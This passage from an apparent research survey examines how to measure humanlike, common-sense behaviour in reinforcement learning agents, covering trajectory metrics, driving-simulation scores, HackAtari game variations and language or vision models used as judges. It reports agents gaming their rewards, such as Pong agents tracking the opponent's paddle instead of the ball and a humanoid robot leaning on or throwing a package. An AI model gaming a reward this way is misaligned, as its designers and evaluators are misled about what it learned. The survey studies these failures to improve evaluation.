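If speed doesn't matter, researchers can use dynamic time warping, a standard method that can match one point on a path to several points on another. Suppose a person moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and an agent through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Comparing them moment by moment gives a gap of 1 from the second moment on. Dynamic time warping matches both of the agent's zeros to the person's one and gives no difference. This is reasonable if a robot starts late, but the method would also give no difference if a car stopped for no reason in the middle of a junction.

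The MAQ and HiMAQ teams computed trajectory scores too, alongside their surveys of human judges.

### Testing whether two sets of runs have the same source

A path distance requires a person and an agent to do the same task from the same starting point. In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) instead test whether short movements by people and agents could have come from the same source, even if they occurred in different places. The test works as follows:

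1. Cut every run into snippets of 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive positions, and shift each snippet so that it starts at zero. Only the movement then matters, not the location.
2. Draw a random sample of human snippets and a random sample of agent snippets, and compute the distance between the samples. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Mix all the snippets together, draw pairs of samples from the mixture and compute another 1,000 distances.
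4. Compare the two sets of distances. If people and agents move alike, mixing their snippets should make no difference.

The distance in steps 2 and 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are human snippets, y and y′ are agent snippets, and k measures how similar two snippets are. The result is large when snippets resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group.

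The researchers set a threshold so that a share α of the distances from step 2 fall below it. The final score, called the p-value, is the share of distances from the mixture that exceed this threshold. If the two sources are identical, the p-value should be about 1 − α, or 90% when α is 0.10. It drops towards zero as the sources become easier to tell apart.

Colbert and Saeedi applied the test to recordings from the Navigation Turing Test. With snippets of four positions and α at 0.10, two random halves of the human data scored 90.5% against each other, while the hybrid agent scored 19.6% against the human data and the symbolic agent scored 8.6%. Judges ranked the agents in the same order when they compared the two directly, but when they compared each agent with real people, they found the hybrid agent easier to tell from a human. Agreement on the order of two agents is also weak evidence,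 because random guessing would produce the right order half the time.

The same player's runs could appear in both halves, so the 90.5% does not measure how much people differ. The researchers' own experiment provides a better baseline. In it, two people, a reinforcement learning agent and a scripted agent each collected tokens in the same 40 mazes. With snippets of four positions, the two people scored 70.1% against each other. The reinforcement learning agent scored 74.2% against the two people combined, so by this measure it was closer to people than they were to each other. With snippets of 16 positions, the two people were slightly closer to each other (79.4%) than the reinforcement learning agent was to them (74.7%).

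This does not mean the agent is more humanlike than a person, because the combined recordings contain both players' styles. An agent whose style falls somewhere between the two can be close to the mixture without resembling either player. A fairer comparison would test the agent and each person against a group of other people.

The score also does not show that the agent navigated sensibly. The agent fell off the map 0.18 times per maze, while one person fell 0.03 times and the other never did. Falls are too rare to have much effect on a large collection of snippets. Some runs also lasted thousands of steps, so a snippet of 32 positions is too short to show whether an agent is searching the maze or walking in circles.

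The scripted agent scored 0%, although it collected every token and took the fewest steps per section of maze. But it was not a good example of common sense, because enemies attacked it far more often than they attacked the other players.

The p-values are useful for ranking agents but are not percentages of human-likeness. They depend on α and on the number of snippets in each sample. With a large enough sample, even a trivial difference can give a p-value near zero, so the researchers kept their samples small. They used 250 snippets per sample for the Navigation Turing Test and 1,000 for the mazes, so the 19.6% and the 74.2% are not comparable.

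### Counting shakes and spins

Comparing all of an agent's movements with recorded human behaviour gives little idea of what is wrong with them. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead measured two habits that make agents in three-dimensional games look unnatural: shaking from side to side and spinning around.

The shaking cost is the number of times the agent reverses direction in its last eight actions, ignoring pauses, divided by seven, the most reversals possible. For example, the sequence left, right, pause, left, left, right, pause, pause contains three reversals, so its shaking cost is 3/7. The spinning cost is 1 each time the agent completes a full turn in one direction.

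The researchers subtracted these costs from the reward, using a weight that increased as the agent's score approached a target. The agent could therefore learn the game first and reduce the costs later. They suggest setting the target at 80% of the best score that an agent achieved without the costs.

They tested the method in Banana Collector, a game in which the agent picks up yellow bananas and avoids blue ones. For comparison, eight people played a total of 80 games. One version of the method reduced both shaking and spinning to about the human level, which for spinning was nearly zero. Its score stayed close to the original agent's and above the human average.

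Another agent had a fixed weight on the costs. It almost stopped shaking, which put it below the human level, but by the end of training it spun about as much as the original agent. It also had the lowest score of all the trained agents. A researcher who counted only shaking and assumed that less was better would have wrongly picked this agent.

The costs can also penalize sensible behaviour. In one of four further games, the agent has to look around to find a hidden platform. When the agent began to score well, the weight on the costs rose and discouraged it from turning, which made the platform harder to find and lowered its score. The cost does not take into account what the agent is doing, so it penalizes turning even when a person would also turn around a lot, such as when looking for lost keys.

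### Comparing choices instead of movements

An agent may move naturally and still make strange decisions. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares an agent's choices in Bleeding Edge, the team-based game described earlier, with those people made in more than 100,000 games. The agent learned by imitating recorded play, not by reinforcement learning, but the same comparison would work for a reinforcement learning agent.

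The researchers defined pairs of options and looked for moments when a player could choose either. In one pair, a healthy enemy is nearby and the player can attack or run away. For each option, they calculated

P(x) = completions x steps later / moments when both options were available

They repeated this for several pairs and compared players on three scales: fighting or fleeing, exploring or going straight for a goal, and playing alone or with teammates.

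People varied noticeably on the first two scales. They fled more often than they fought, but some were much more willing to fight than others. Nearly all the agent's runs showed the same tendency to flee. In one comparison, people usually went straight for the nearest power cells, which teams need for points, while the agent was about as likely to move away from them. As a character called Daemon, people spent about 56% of their time playing with teammates, while the agent played alone about 70% of the time.

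The last two differences may reflect how well the agent understands the task, since wandering away from the power cells and ignoring teammates are odd ways to play a team game about collecting them. A comparison of walking styles could easily have missed these differences. The players' scores did not explain where they fell on the researchers' map of fighting and fleeing, so score alone would not have revealed these differences in style either.

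The agent's uniformity is harder to interpret. For the Daemon analysis, the researchers compared 123 people with 116 "AI players", but all 116 were runs of a single trained network, which naturally varies less than different people do. The human data also came from full games, at least three per person, whereas the agent's runs lasted one minute each. A better test of uniformity would compare the network's runs with many games by one person, or many separately trained agents with many people.

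### Human-likeness in simulated driving

Driving researchers have a shared measure of human-likeness, unlike most researchers who study game-playing agents. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving car company Waymo launched in 2023, scores simulated road users by how well their behaviour fits recorded traffic. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, explains the calculation:

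1. Run the policy 32 times from the start of a recorded scene.
2. For each road user, collect all the simulated values of a feature, such as speed, in a histogram.
3. Look up how probable the recorded driver's values are according to that histogram. If the driver was going at 10 metres per second and 40% of the simulated speeds were in that range, the probability is 0.4.
4. Average these probabilities, then combine nine features into one weighted score.

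Collisions and leaving the road each make up 25% of the total score. For both, the score depends only on whether the event happened at least once in a run. Cornelisse tested this by adding false collisions to perfect copies of human trajectories. One collision in each of the 32 runs lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every time step of a single run barely changed it.

On scenes without recorded accidents, perfect copies of human driving scored 0.82 and a random policy scored 0.454. A score of 0.7 is therefore much closer to the top of the practical range than it looks, only 0.12 below a perfect copy.

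The recordings also contain errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the trajectories included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to mistakes in the data, since the recordings show ordinary driving. She also tested an imaginary driver that copied people exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

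*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports a real case of this problem. Noise in the data made a recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. A reinforcement learning policy that stayed safely on the road scored much lower than one that had only learned to imitate. According to the paper, the challenge's organizers had recognized the issue and planned to revise the scoring in 2025.

Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play study shows how far realism and safety can diverge, even among working policies. The collisions in the table are those the policy caused while driving among replayed human traffic.

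| Training | Human driving data | Realism score | Collisions it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play, kept close to human driving | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Imitation model | Up to 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

A small amount of human data improved both measures. But the imitation model, which had the highest realism score, caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy with 30 minutes of human data. The researchers also describe this policy as more considerate, because it kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions and avoided cutting in. These are the norms that matter for common sense, but the evidence that the policy followed them is the researchers' own reading of selected videos.

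Cars in replayed traffic cannot react to the agent, so one may drive into it from behind when a real driver would have braked. The team therefore separated the collisions that the agent caused from the rest.

It also matters whether a policy was trained on the kind of data used to score it. *SPACeR* (2025) reports that self-play became substantially more realistic when the policy had to stay close to a model trained on human driving. This is useful for building realistic traffic, but such training should make the policy resemble human recordings more closely. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a self-play system trained without recorded human driving. A high realism score for such a system would be more surprising, and would be evidence that human-like driving can emerge from the task itself.

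In *Interactive Driving Turing Test with Think-Aloud Protocol*, participants shared a simulated road with a driver model and with human drivers. They rated the model as less realistic and less predictable, although they correctly identified which was which only 67% of the time. Their comments while driving pointed to specific faults, such as unrealistic merging, which are easier to act on than a low score.

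### When people are an uneven standard

People often solve the same problem in different ways, and combining their recordings carelessly can make a senseless solution look typical. Suppose half the people crossing a room pass one metre to the left of a table and the other half pass one metre to the right. Their average path goes straight through the table, so an agent that walks into the table is closer to the average than one that goes round it.

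Measuring the distance to each person separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As it passes the table on the left, an agent is 0 metres from half the people and 2 metres from the rest, an average of 1 metre. The agent that hits the table is 1 metre from everyone, so its average is the same. If the researcher squares the distances before averaging them, as is common, the sensible agent scores 2 and the agent that hits the table scores 1, so the collision counts as closer to human behaviour.

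Measuring distance only to the nearest recorded person gives the right answer here, because the agent on the left then has a distance of 0. But this rule also gives a perfect score to an agent that copies the one person who got lost. Researchers can reduce that risk by removing failed recordings, but they must then decide what counts as a failure. Cornelisse suggests treating collisions and departures from the road as separate safety requirements, so that an agent no longer gains by copying mistakes.

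More recordings capture more of the ordinary variation in human behaviour, and researchers can use them to report how far people are from one another on the same scale as the agent's distance from people. But they don't show whether a route that nobody took is sensible. An agent that leaves a building through a newly unlocked side door and one that leaves through a window may be equally far from every recorded path, so someone has to look at the runs to tell them apart.

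## Changing the task to see what the agent has learned

An agent can act as a sensible person would, but for the wrong reason. Counts, videos and comparisons with recorded play cannot reveal this as long as the right and wrong reasons lead to the same actions. Researchers can test for it with a controlled experiment, in which they change something about a trained agent's task that would not trouble a person and see whether the agent still succeeds. If it fails, it was probably relying on whatever they changed.

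A shortcut is a cue that works in training but is not what the task is about. When Klissarov and colleagues repaired the Oracle task, they closed a loophole they had already seen an agent use. The experiments in this section test for shortcuts that do not show up in ordinary play.

### Pong and the wrong paddle

Pong is a simple form of table tennis, and one of the easiest Atari games for an agent to learn. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Trained agents usually win by a wide margin. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that they can do this while largely ignoring the ball. The shortcut works like this:

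1. The game's program moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay.
2. The paddle and the ball are therefore almost always at the same height. The correlation between their heights was 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play.
3. An agent that lines up its own paddle with the opponent's is also lined up with the ball, so it returns the ball and earns the same reward as an agent that watches the ball.

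The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue. The shortcut never shows up in ordinary play because the opponent always follows the ball.

The researchers noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent, called a SCoBot, lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree for Pong tested the vertical distance between the two paddles.

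To find out whether ordinary neural networks had learned the same thing, the team made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The ball was still visible, yet both the networks and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The team then trained a SCoBot without the opponent in its list of objects, and this agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Its success showed that hiding the opponent had not made the game unplayable.

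Importance maps, a common way of inspecting a network, would have missed the problem. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. The map for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like what a good player would watch. It shows that the opponent's paddle matters to the agent but not why, and a person might also watch that paddle to aim past it.

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent is supposed to reach a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when researchers moved the coin, trained agents ran past it to the end of the level.

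### Making Atari games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* applies the same kind of test to many games. Its test set, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations on more than 33 Atari games, and most of the variations are simplifications. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers overwrite values in memory while the game runs. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, their program holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent.

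They preferred simplifications because a failure on a harder game could just mean the game is harder. They count a change as a simplification if people do at least as well after it as before.

The main test used 17 games and 32 variations to compare six types of agent that learn from the screen image: DQN, MDQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA. They differ mainly in their learning algorithm, though IMPALA also uses a more complex network. Each agent had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames, and could not learn further during the test. Every type did worse on the variations overall, but IMPALA's average score stayed above that of expert human players.

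The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15, and the other algorithms' performance dropped more.

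The table shows some of the scores before and after the change.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
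| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Freeway is perhaps the most striking case. The player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN had learned to cross between moving cars, but when the traffic stood still and the chicken only had to walk, the agent no longer got across at all.

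People struggled with the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man too. The researchers suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe route that did not exist in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people also rely on shortcuts, though their performance fell much less than the agents' did.

### Working out the size of a drop

The study measures the effect of a change with this formula:

change = ((M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)) / |M_old − R_old|

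M is the player's score and R is the score of an agent that acts at random, each on the new or the old version of the game. A result of 0 means that nothing changed, and −100% means that the player is now no better than random. For DQN on Pong, where the random agent scores −20.62 on both versions, the calculation goes as follows:

1. On the original game, DQN is 19 + 20.62 = 39.62 points above random.
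2. Against the lazy opponent, it is −15 + 20.62 = 5.62 points above random.
3. The change is (5.62 − 39.62) / 39.62, or −86%.

The same calculation gives −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people. But the 55% is a gain of only three points, because people were barely better than random on the original task. The 95% intervals for their two scores also overlap heavily (−18 to −10 on the original, −17 to −6 on the variation), so the gain may be due to chance.

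The formula compares each player only with itself. After its 86% drop, DQN played about as well as people had played the original game, and IMPALA still beat people by 18 points. In Space Invaders, DQN lost 91% of its advantage over random play when the shields moved by three pixels, but still scored higher than people. These results show that the agents' skill depended on details that made little or no difference to people, but they are poor evidence that people play better than agents.

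The formula also works badly when a change alters how many points the game gives. In the changed version of Asterix, the random agent scored 2,063 instead of 219, probably because the new objects are worth more. C51's score rose from 7,766 to 81,812, a 957% improvement by this formula. Subtracting the random score does not correct for the change in points, so a player whose skill had not changed could appear to have improved greatly. People's scores in Asterix also rose, probably for the same reason.

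### Why an agent might fail an easier game

A drop in score shows that the agent's policy depended on what the researchers changed, but it does not necessarily mean the agent lacks common sense.

In Boxing, the agent presumably knows how to box but may not recognize its own boxer, because it has never seen a red one. Evidence for this comes from other agents in the study, which used the same learning algorithm as PPO but received simplified images that showed only the objects. One of them scored 96 with both the original colours and the red boxer, while PPO with ordinary images fell from 99 to −1.

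Colour doesn't always matter, even to the agents that see ordinary images. When the researchers turned all the blocks in Breakout red, PPO's score went from 391 to 413. When they turned the paddle and ball red instead, its score fell to 4.

Simplified images solve only part of the problem. Agents that work with lists of objects handled new colours well but did much worse after most changes to the rules or the movement of objects. SCoBots did best, with performance drops below 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

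Agents score zero for a different reason in the version of Kangaroo with no monkeys to punch. They neglect to rescue the kangaroo's child in the original game because they can get more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes their source of points. The score of zero is good evidence that the agents never learned the game's purpose, which is one part of common sense. It is weaker evidence that they failed to adapt, since they had no sensible behaviour to adapt. When Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot extra reward for moving towards the child, it learned to complete the level.

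Agents may also fail because their training was too narrow. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with fewer variations, tested this by training some PPO agents on the changed games from the start. The table shows six of its nine variations.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variation | Trained and tested on the variation |
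|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Kangaroo: no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, and in the three the table leaves out, the network could learn the changed version well. Its failure came from its training experience, not from a limit on what it could learn.

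Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are unusual because even agents trained on the safe versions, which have no enemies, scored nothing. People found these versions much easier, and their average score in Kangaroo rose from 2,344 to 12,200. But the agents learn from reward, and without enemies they never received any.

An agent that trains only on ordinary Pong cannot learn that the ball matters and the opponent's paddle does not, because both cues lead to the same reward. The people in these studies had no better evidence and far less practice, but a lifetime of experience with balls meant they knew what the game was about before they started. "Common sense" refers to this kind of knowledge, so in Pong, narrow training and a lack of common sense describe the same fault.

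An experiment could also remove the familiar cues that help people, for example by changing a game so that ladders look like walls, enemies look like treasure and objects fall upwards. People should then lose much of their advantage, while an agent that starts with no expectations should learn the new game about as quickly as the old one. This would measure how much people's prior knowledge helps them. HackAtari more narrowly measures how well an agent's learned behaviour carries over to a changed game.

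### How far the comparison with people can be trusted

The researchers chose the 15 variations for the human study partly because most agents did worse on them. Their results therefore show that agents fail at easier versions of many games, but not how often they would fail at a randomly chosen simplification. Some simplifications in the wider test helped the agents a great deal. In one that was not among the 15, the researchers made the flying enemies in StarGunner stand still, and DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 while IMPALA's rose more than fivefold.

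Everyone in the human study played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may have come from that practice. A second group that played the original game for the final 15 minutes would have shown how much the practice contributed.

People could also keep learning as they played the changed version, but the agents could not. The study used each person's typical score across several games, so a person who was confused at first had time to recover. Comparing the agents with each person's first game after the change would be fairer. Practice might explain why a person does somewhat better at Freeway, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it cannot account for an agent that stops crossing the road once the cars have stopped.

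The results also apply only to agents that each learned a single game. The study did not test agents that plan ahead with a learned model of the game, and such agents might depend less on shortcuts.

Even the agents it did test differed widely. In Pong, IMPALA's score hardly fell against the lazy opponent, and the scores of two agents with simplified images fell only from about 18 to about 12. The researchers suggest that IMPALA benefits from the way it collects experience and updates its policy, but its network was also different, and no experiment separated the two effects. The agents with simplified images had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so they may have had less time to come to rely on the shortcut.

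### Tests from research on animals

Changing one detail of a familiar game is a very mild test. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues proposed a more demanding one. They argue that human common sense rests on an understanding of objects, space and causality, which many animals share to some degree. Animals can't explain what they understand, so biologists developed experiments that test it through behaviour alone. These experiments also suit a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. In the Animal-AI environment, for instance, the agent moves around an arena and earns reward by touching green spheres, which replace food.

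One such experiment tested whether rooks, a kind of crow, understood a device called a trap-tube. It worked as follows:

1. The bird sees food inside a transparent tube, with a stick that can move it.
2. If the bird moves the stick in the right direction, the food comes out. In the other direction, the food falls into a trap and is lost.
3. Once the bird has learned to get the food, the experimenters give it new tubes with the same working parts in a different arrangement.

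A bird that has only learned which end to pull should fail with the new tubes. Some of the rooks succeeded within a few attempts, and the experimenters took this as evidence that those birds understood how the trap worked.

Another test examines whether an animal knows that objects still exist when they are out of sight. While the animal watches, the experimenter hides food in one of three containers and then swaps that container with an empty one. An animal that searches where it last saw the food will choose the wrong container. To choose correctly, the animal has to work out that the hidden food moved with its container.

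Shanahan and colleagues stress that biologists designed these tests to detect abilities an animal already has. An agent can learn almost any single test by trial and error given enough attempts, so success after such training is very little evidence that it has the ability. If an agent practised the hiding test with one kind of container and then passed it with another, that would still not convince them. They want agents to train on quite different tasks that involve hidden objects, and then pass the animal test at the first attempt or within a few.

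By this standard, HackAtari is much better at exposing a lack of understanding than at confirming that an agent has it. Failing because a shield has moved three pixels is strong evidence that an agent understood little, but succeeding is almost no evidence of understanding, because an agent could cope with such a small change without understanding anything about shields. Success on a trap-tube that an agent has never seen would be impressive, but failure could have many causes, such as an inability to handle the stick.

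Researchers do not yet have a good way to measure how much a test differs from an agent's training. Shanahan and colleagues list this as an open question. Without such a measure, it is hard to say how much credit an agent deserves for passing.

These tests also cover only the changes that somebody thought to make. The SCoBot that trained without seeing its opponent in Pong was bound to cope when the opponent became invisible. It might still depend on the speed of the ball or the size of its own paddle, which nobody would know without changing those too. The HackAtari researchers expect a related problem as their test set becomes popular, because developers may end up with agents that suit its particular variations. They still think an agent trained only on the original game would probably have learned the real task if it could handle enough different variations.

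Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal from animal research covers only part of common sense. It tests whether an agent understands solid objects and containers, but not whether it understands what people believe or feel, or how to behave towards them.

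## Scores given by language and vision models

Human judges are slow, so some researchers instead use a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images. Such a model can score thousands of runs for much less money, and another team can repeat the scoring with the same model and instructions.

Motif used a language model's preferences as a reward. Using a model as a judge is riskier. Researchers usually discover a faulty reward when they evaluate the agent, but if the model doing the evaluation is faulty, they are unlikely to discover the mistake later in the study.

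Before relying on a language or vision model to score agents, a researcher has to show that its scores match people's judgements of the same kind of behaviour. A high rate of agreement is not enough. If people judge that 90 of 100 agents behave well, a model that passes every agent agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 bad ones. How much people agree with each other also matters, since a model can't match all of them when they disagree.

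### A comic strip as a second reward

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to use a model instead of a person to judge whether behavior follows norms. The model was a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so every sentence comes with a label. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text.

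For any described action, the classifier produces one number for how acceptable it seems (L₊) and another for how unacceptable (L₋). The team tried three ways of using them:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by L₊.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by L₊ − L₋, so an action that seems unacceptable can turn a reward into a penalty.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and multiplies the policy's preference for each action by L₊ − L₋ just before the agent chooses.

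The agents played three small text games. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can help or annoy teammates. In Superhero World, the hero can stop a bank robbery by violence or by a longer, peaceful route. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns reward for stamping forms and misses some of that reward if they help a customer.

An agent trained on the task reward alone took the violent route in Superhero World because it was shorter. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one, without lowering their final task score. In Clerk World, which was harder, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone, while GG-shaped helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

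The formulas may explain part of this. If helping a customer earns no task reward, GG-pos and GG-mix multiply zero by the classifier's score, so the result is still zero. The agent's designer has to decide how many unstamped forms a helped customer is worth, and the classifier's score doesn't measure that.

The classifier's opinions were also odd. The table shows its average scores for some of the actions.

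| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Annoying teammates scored nearly as well as helping them, although Playground World was the game most like the comic. Walking south scored worse than shooting robbers. Results also depended on how the actions were worded. Fifty people recruited online wrote the phrases describing the actions, with three versions for each action. In Superhero World, GG-mix strongly preferred acceptable actions with two sets of phrases but mixed acceptable and unacceptable ones with the third, because the classifier misclassified some of the phrases in that set.

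Al Nahian and colleagues write that people perceive the resulting behaviour as more normative, but nobody outside the team rated the trained agents. The team labelled the actions itself, counting an action as normative if it was off the shortest route to finishing the task and didn't make the agent fail. If the researchers applied that rule as written, making fun of a teammate and standing around both counted as normative in Playground World. GG-pos and GG-shaped took "normative" actions about 40% of the time in that game, which is hard to interpret without knowing which actions they were.

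### Labels in the source code of games

Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, consists of 25 text adventure games with labels for thousands of actions built into their source code. Each of the 12 possible labels marks an action as good or bad, as affecting the agent or someone else, and as having one of three levels of severity. The labels don't depend on what happened earlier in the game, so breaking into a house is always labeled bad.

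In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) checked these labels against people's opinions. They picked 210 labelled moments at random and showed each one, with the 15 turns before it, to five trained crowd workers. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally relevant. They agreed with the benchmark about whether a moment was good or bad 67% of the time, about both that and who was affected 50% of the time, and about the full label only 24%.

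The workers did not agree very well with each other either. Two workers gave the same good-or-bad answer 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. Together, these figures imply that workers would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, probably because most of the moments got the same answer. Their actual agreement was therefore only about 7 percentage points better than chance.

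Because the finer labels were noisy, the team distinguished only between good and bad in its main results. This makes the harm score more reliable but coarser, since a petty theft counts as much as a killing. The team reports that including severity did not change the trends.

Their agent, GALAD, learns what not to do before it starts playing. Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, estimates the probability that an action in a recorded game is bad. A much smaller model then learns from those recordings to suggest actions, and each example counts in proportion to

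1 − P(bad)

An action that Delphi rates 90% likely to be bad has a tenth of the influence of one it rates harmless. The reinforcement learning agent chooses only among the smaller model's suggestions. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD performed 4% better on tasks than the previous best and behaved harmfully 25% less often than agents built with other alignment methods.

Unlike Clerk World, these games showed no trade-off between conduct and score. This is probably because Clerk World's designers deliberately built in the conflict, while a long adventure game offers many harmful actions that don't help the player.

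The team also divides harm by the percentage of the game completed, because an agent that gets further has more opportunities to do harm. This is fairer to capable agents, but it can make them look less harmful than they are. An agent with a harm score of 12 that completes 6% of a game gets 12 / 6 = 2, while an agent with a harm score of 6 that completes 2% gets 6 / 2 = 3, so the first agent looks better even though it did twice the harm.

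Delphi influenced GALAD's training, but the harm score came from the benchmark's labels, so GALAD could not improve its score just by exploiting Delphi's mistakes. However, the crowd workers who checked those labels read games played by an agent that already knew the solutions, not by GALAD.

### Sixty marks for every task

Vision-language models can judge behaviour that nobody has described in words. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, use one both to improve an agent's reward and to evaluate the result. Their starting point is Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes a reward function as computer code, looks at the training statistics and revises the code. Eureka never looks at what the agent does. The Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds that step:

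1. GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks and writes four or eight candidate reward functions.
2. A policy trains on each of them.
3. GPT-5 looks at images from three runs of each policy, along with the reward values, and gives every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 with a reason.
4. GPT-5 revises the reward function with the highest average, and the cycle repeats, for five rounds in total.

In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a goal. After the first round or two, the robot delivered the package every time, but it did so by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the package. The revised reward function therefore rewarded forward motion only in proportion to the weaker hand's contact. The robot trained with Eureka threw the package to the goal.

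Lee and colleagues report an "alignment rate" alongside the success rate. They train three policies per task, record five videos of each policy, and ask GPT-4.1 to score every video four times, which gives 60 scores per task. The scores range from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct).

| Source of the reward | Arm tasks: alignment | Arm tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
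|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka ranks slightly ahead by success rate but behind by alignment rate. For the package, at least, most people would presumably agree with the alignment ranking.

According to the paper, the team divides the average mark by 5. A policy that always gets the lowest mark, 1, would then score 0.2, so a score of 0.25 is close to the bottom. But the paper also gives an alignment of 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task, which is impossible on this scale. The 0.08 may be a mistake, since it is also that reward's average success rate on the humanoid tasks. Or the team may have used a different conversion, such as (mark − 1) / 4, which starts at 0.

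The percentage improvement depends on how marks are converted to scores. The paper describes RDA's lead over Eureka on the humanoid tasks as a 49% improvement, from 0.47 to 0.70. Subtracting the lowest possible score, 0.2, from both makes it an 85% improvement, from 0.27 to 0.50. Neither percentage means much, because the steps between marks have no natural size. The average marks are more informative. If the team divided by 5, Eureka averaged about 2.4, nearer "mostly incorrect" than "partially correct", and RDA averaged 3.5, halfway between "partially correct" and "mostly correct".

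The 60 marks are also worth much less than 60 independent observations. If σ_run, σ_video and σ_query are the typical variations between training runs, between videos of one policy and between answers about one video, the uncertainty of the average is

√(σ_run² / 3 + σ_video² / 15 + σ_query² / 60)

Suppose they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The result is 0.119, and asking GPT-4.1 about each video a million times would only reduce it to 0.118. The repeated questions show whether the judge is consistent, but if it mistakes a throw for a push, it may well make the same mistake all four times.

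GPT-4.1 also scores how well the video fits the instruction, which is a narrower test than whether the robot shows common sense. The instruction to keep in contact with the package already rules out throwing it. A robot that pushed the package properly but knocked over a bystander might still get a full score, because GPT-4.1's scoring guidelines cover only the goal, the correctness of the actions and their order.

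### One robot, two kinds of judge

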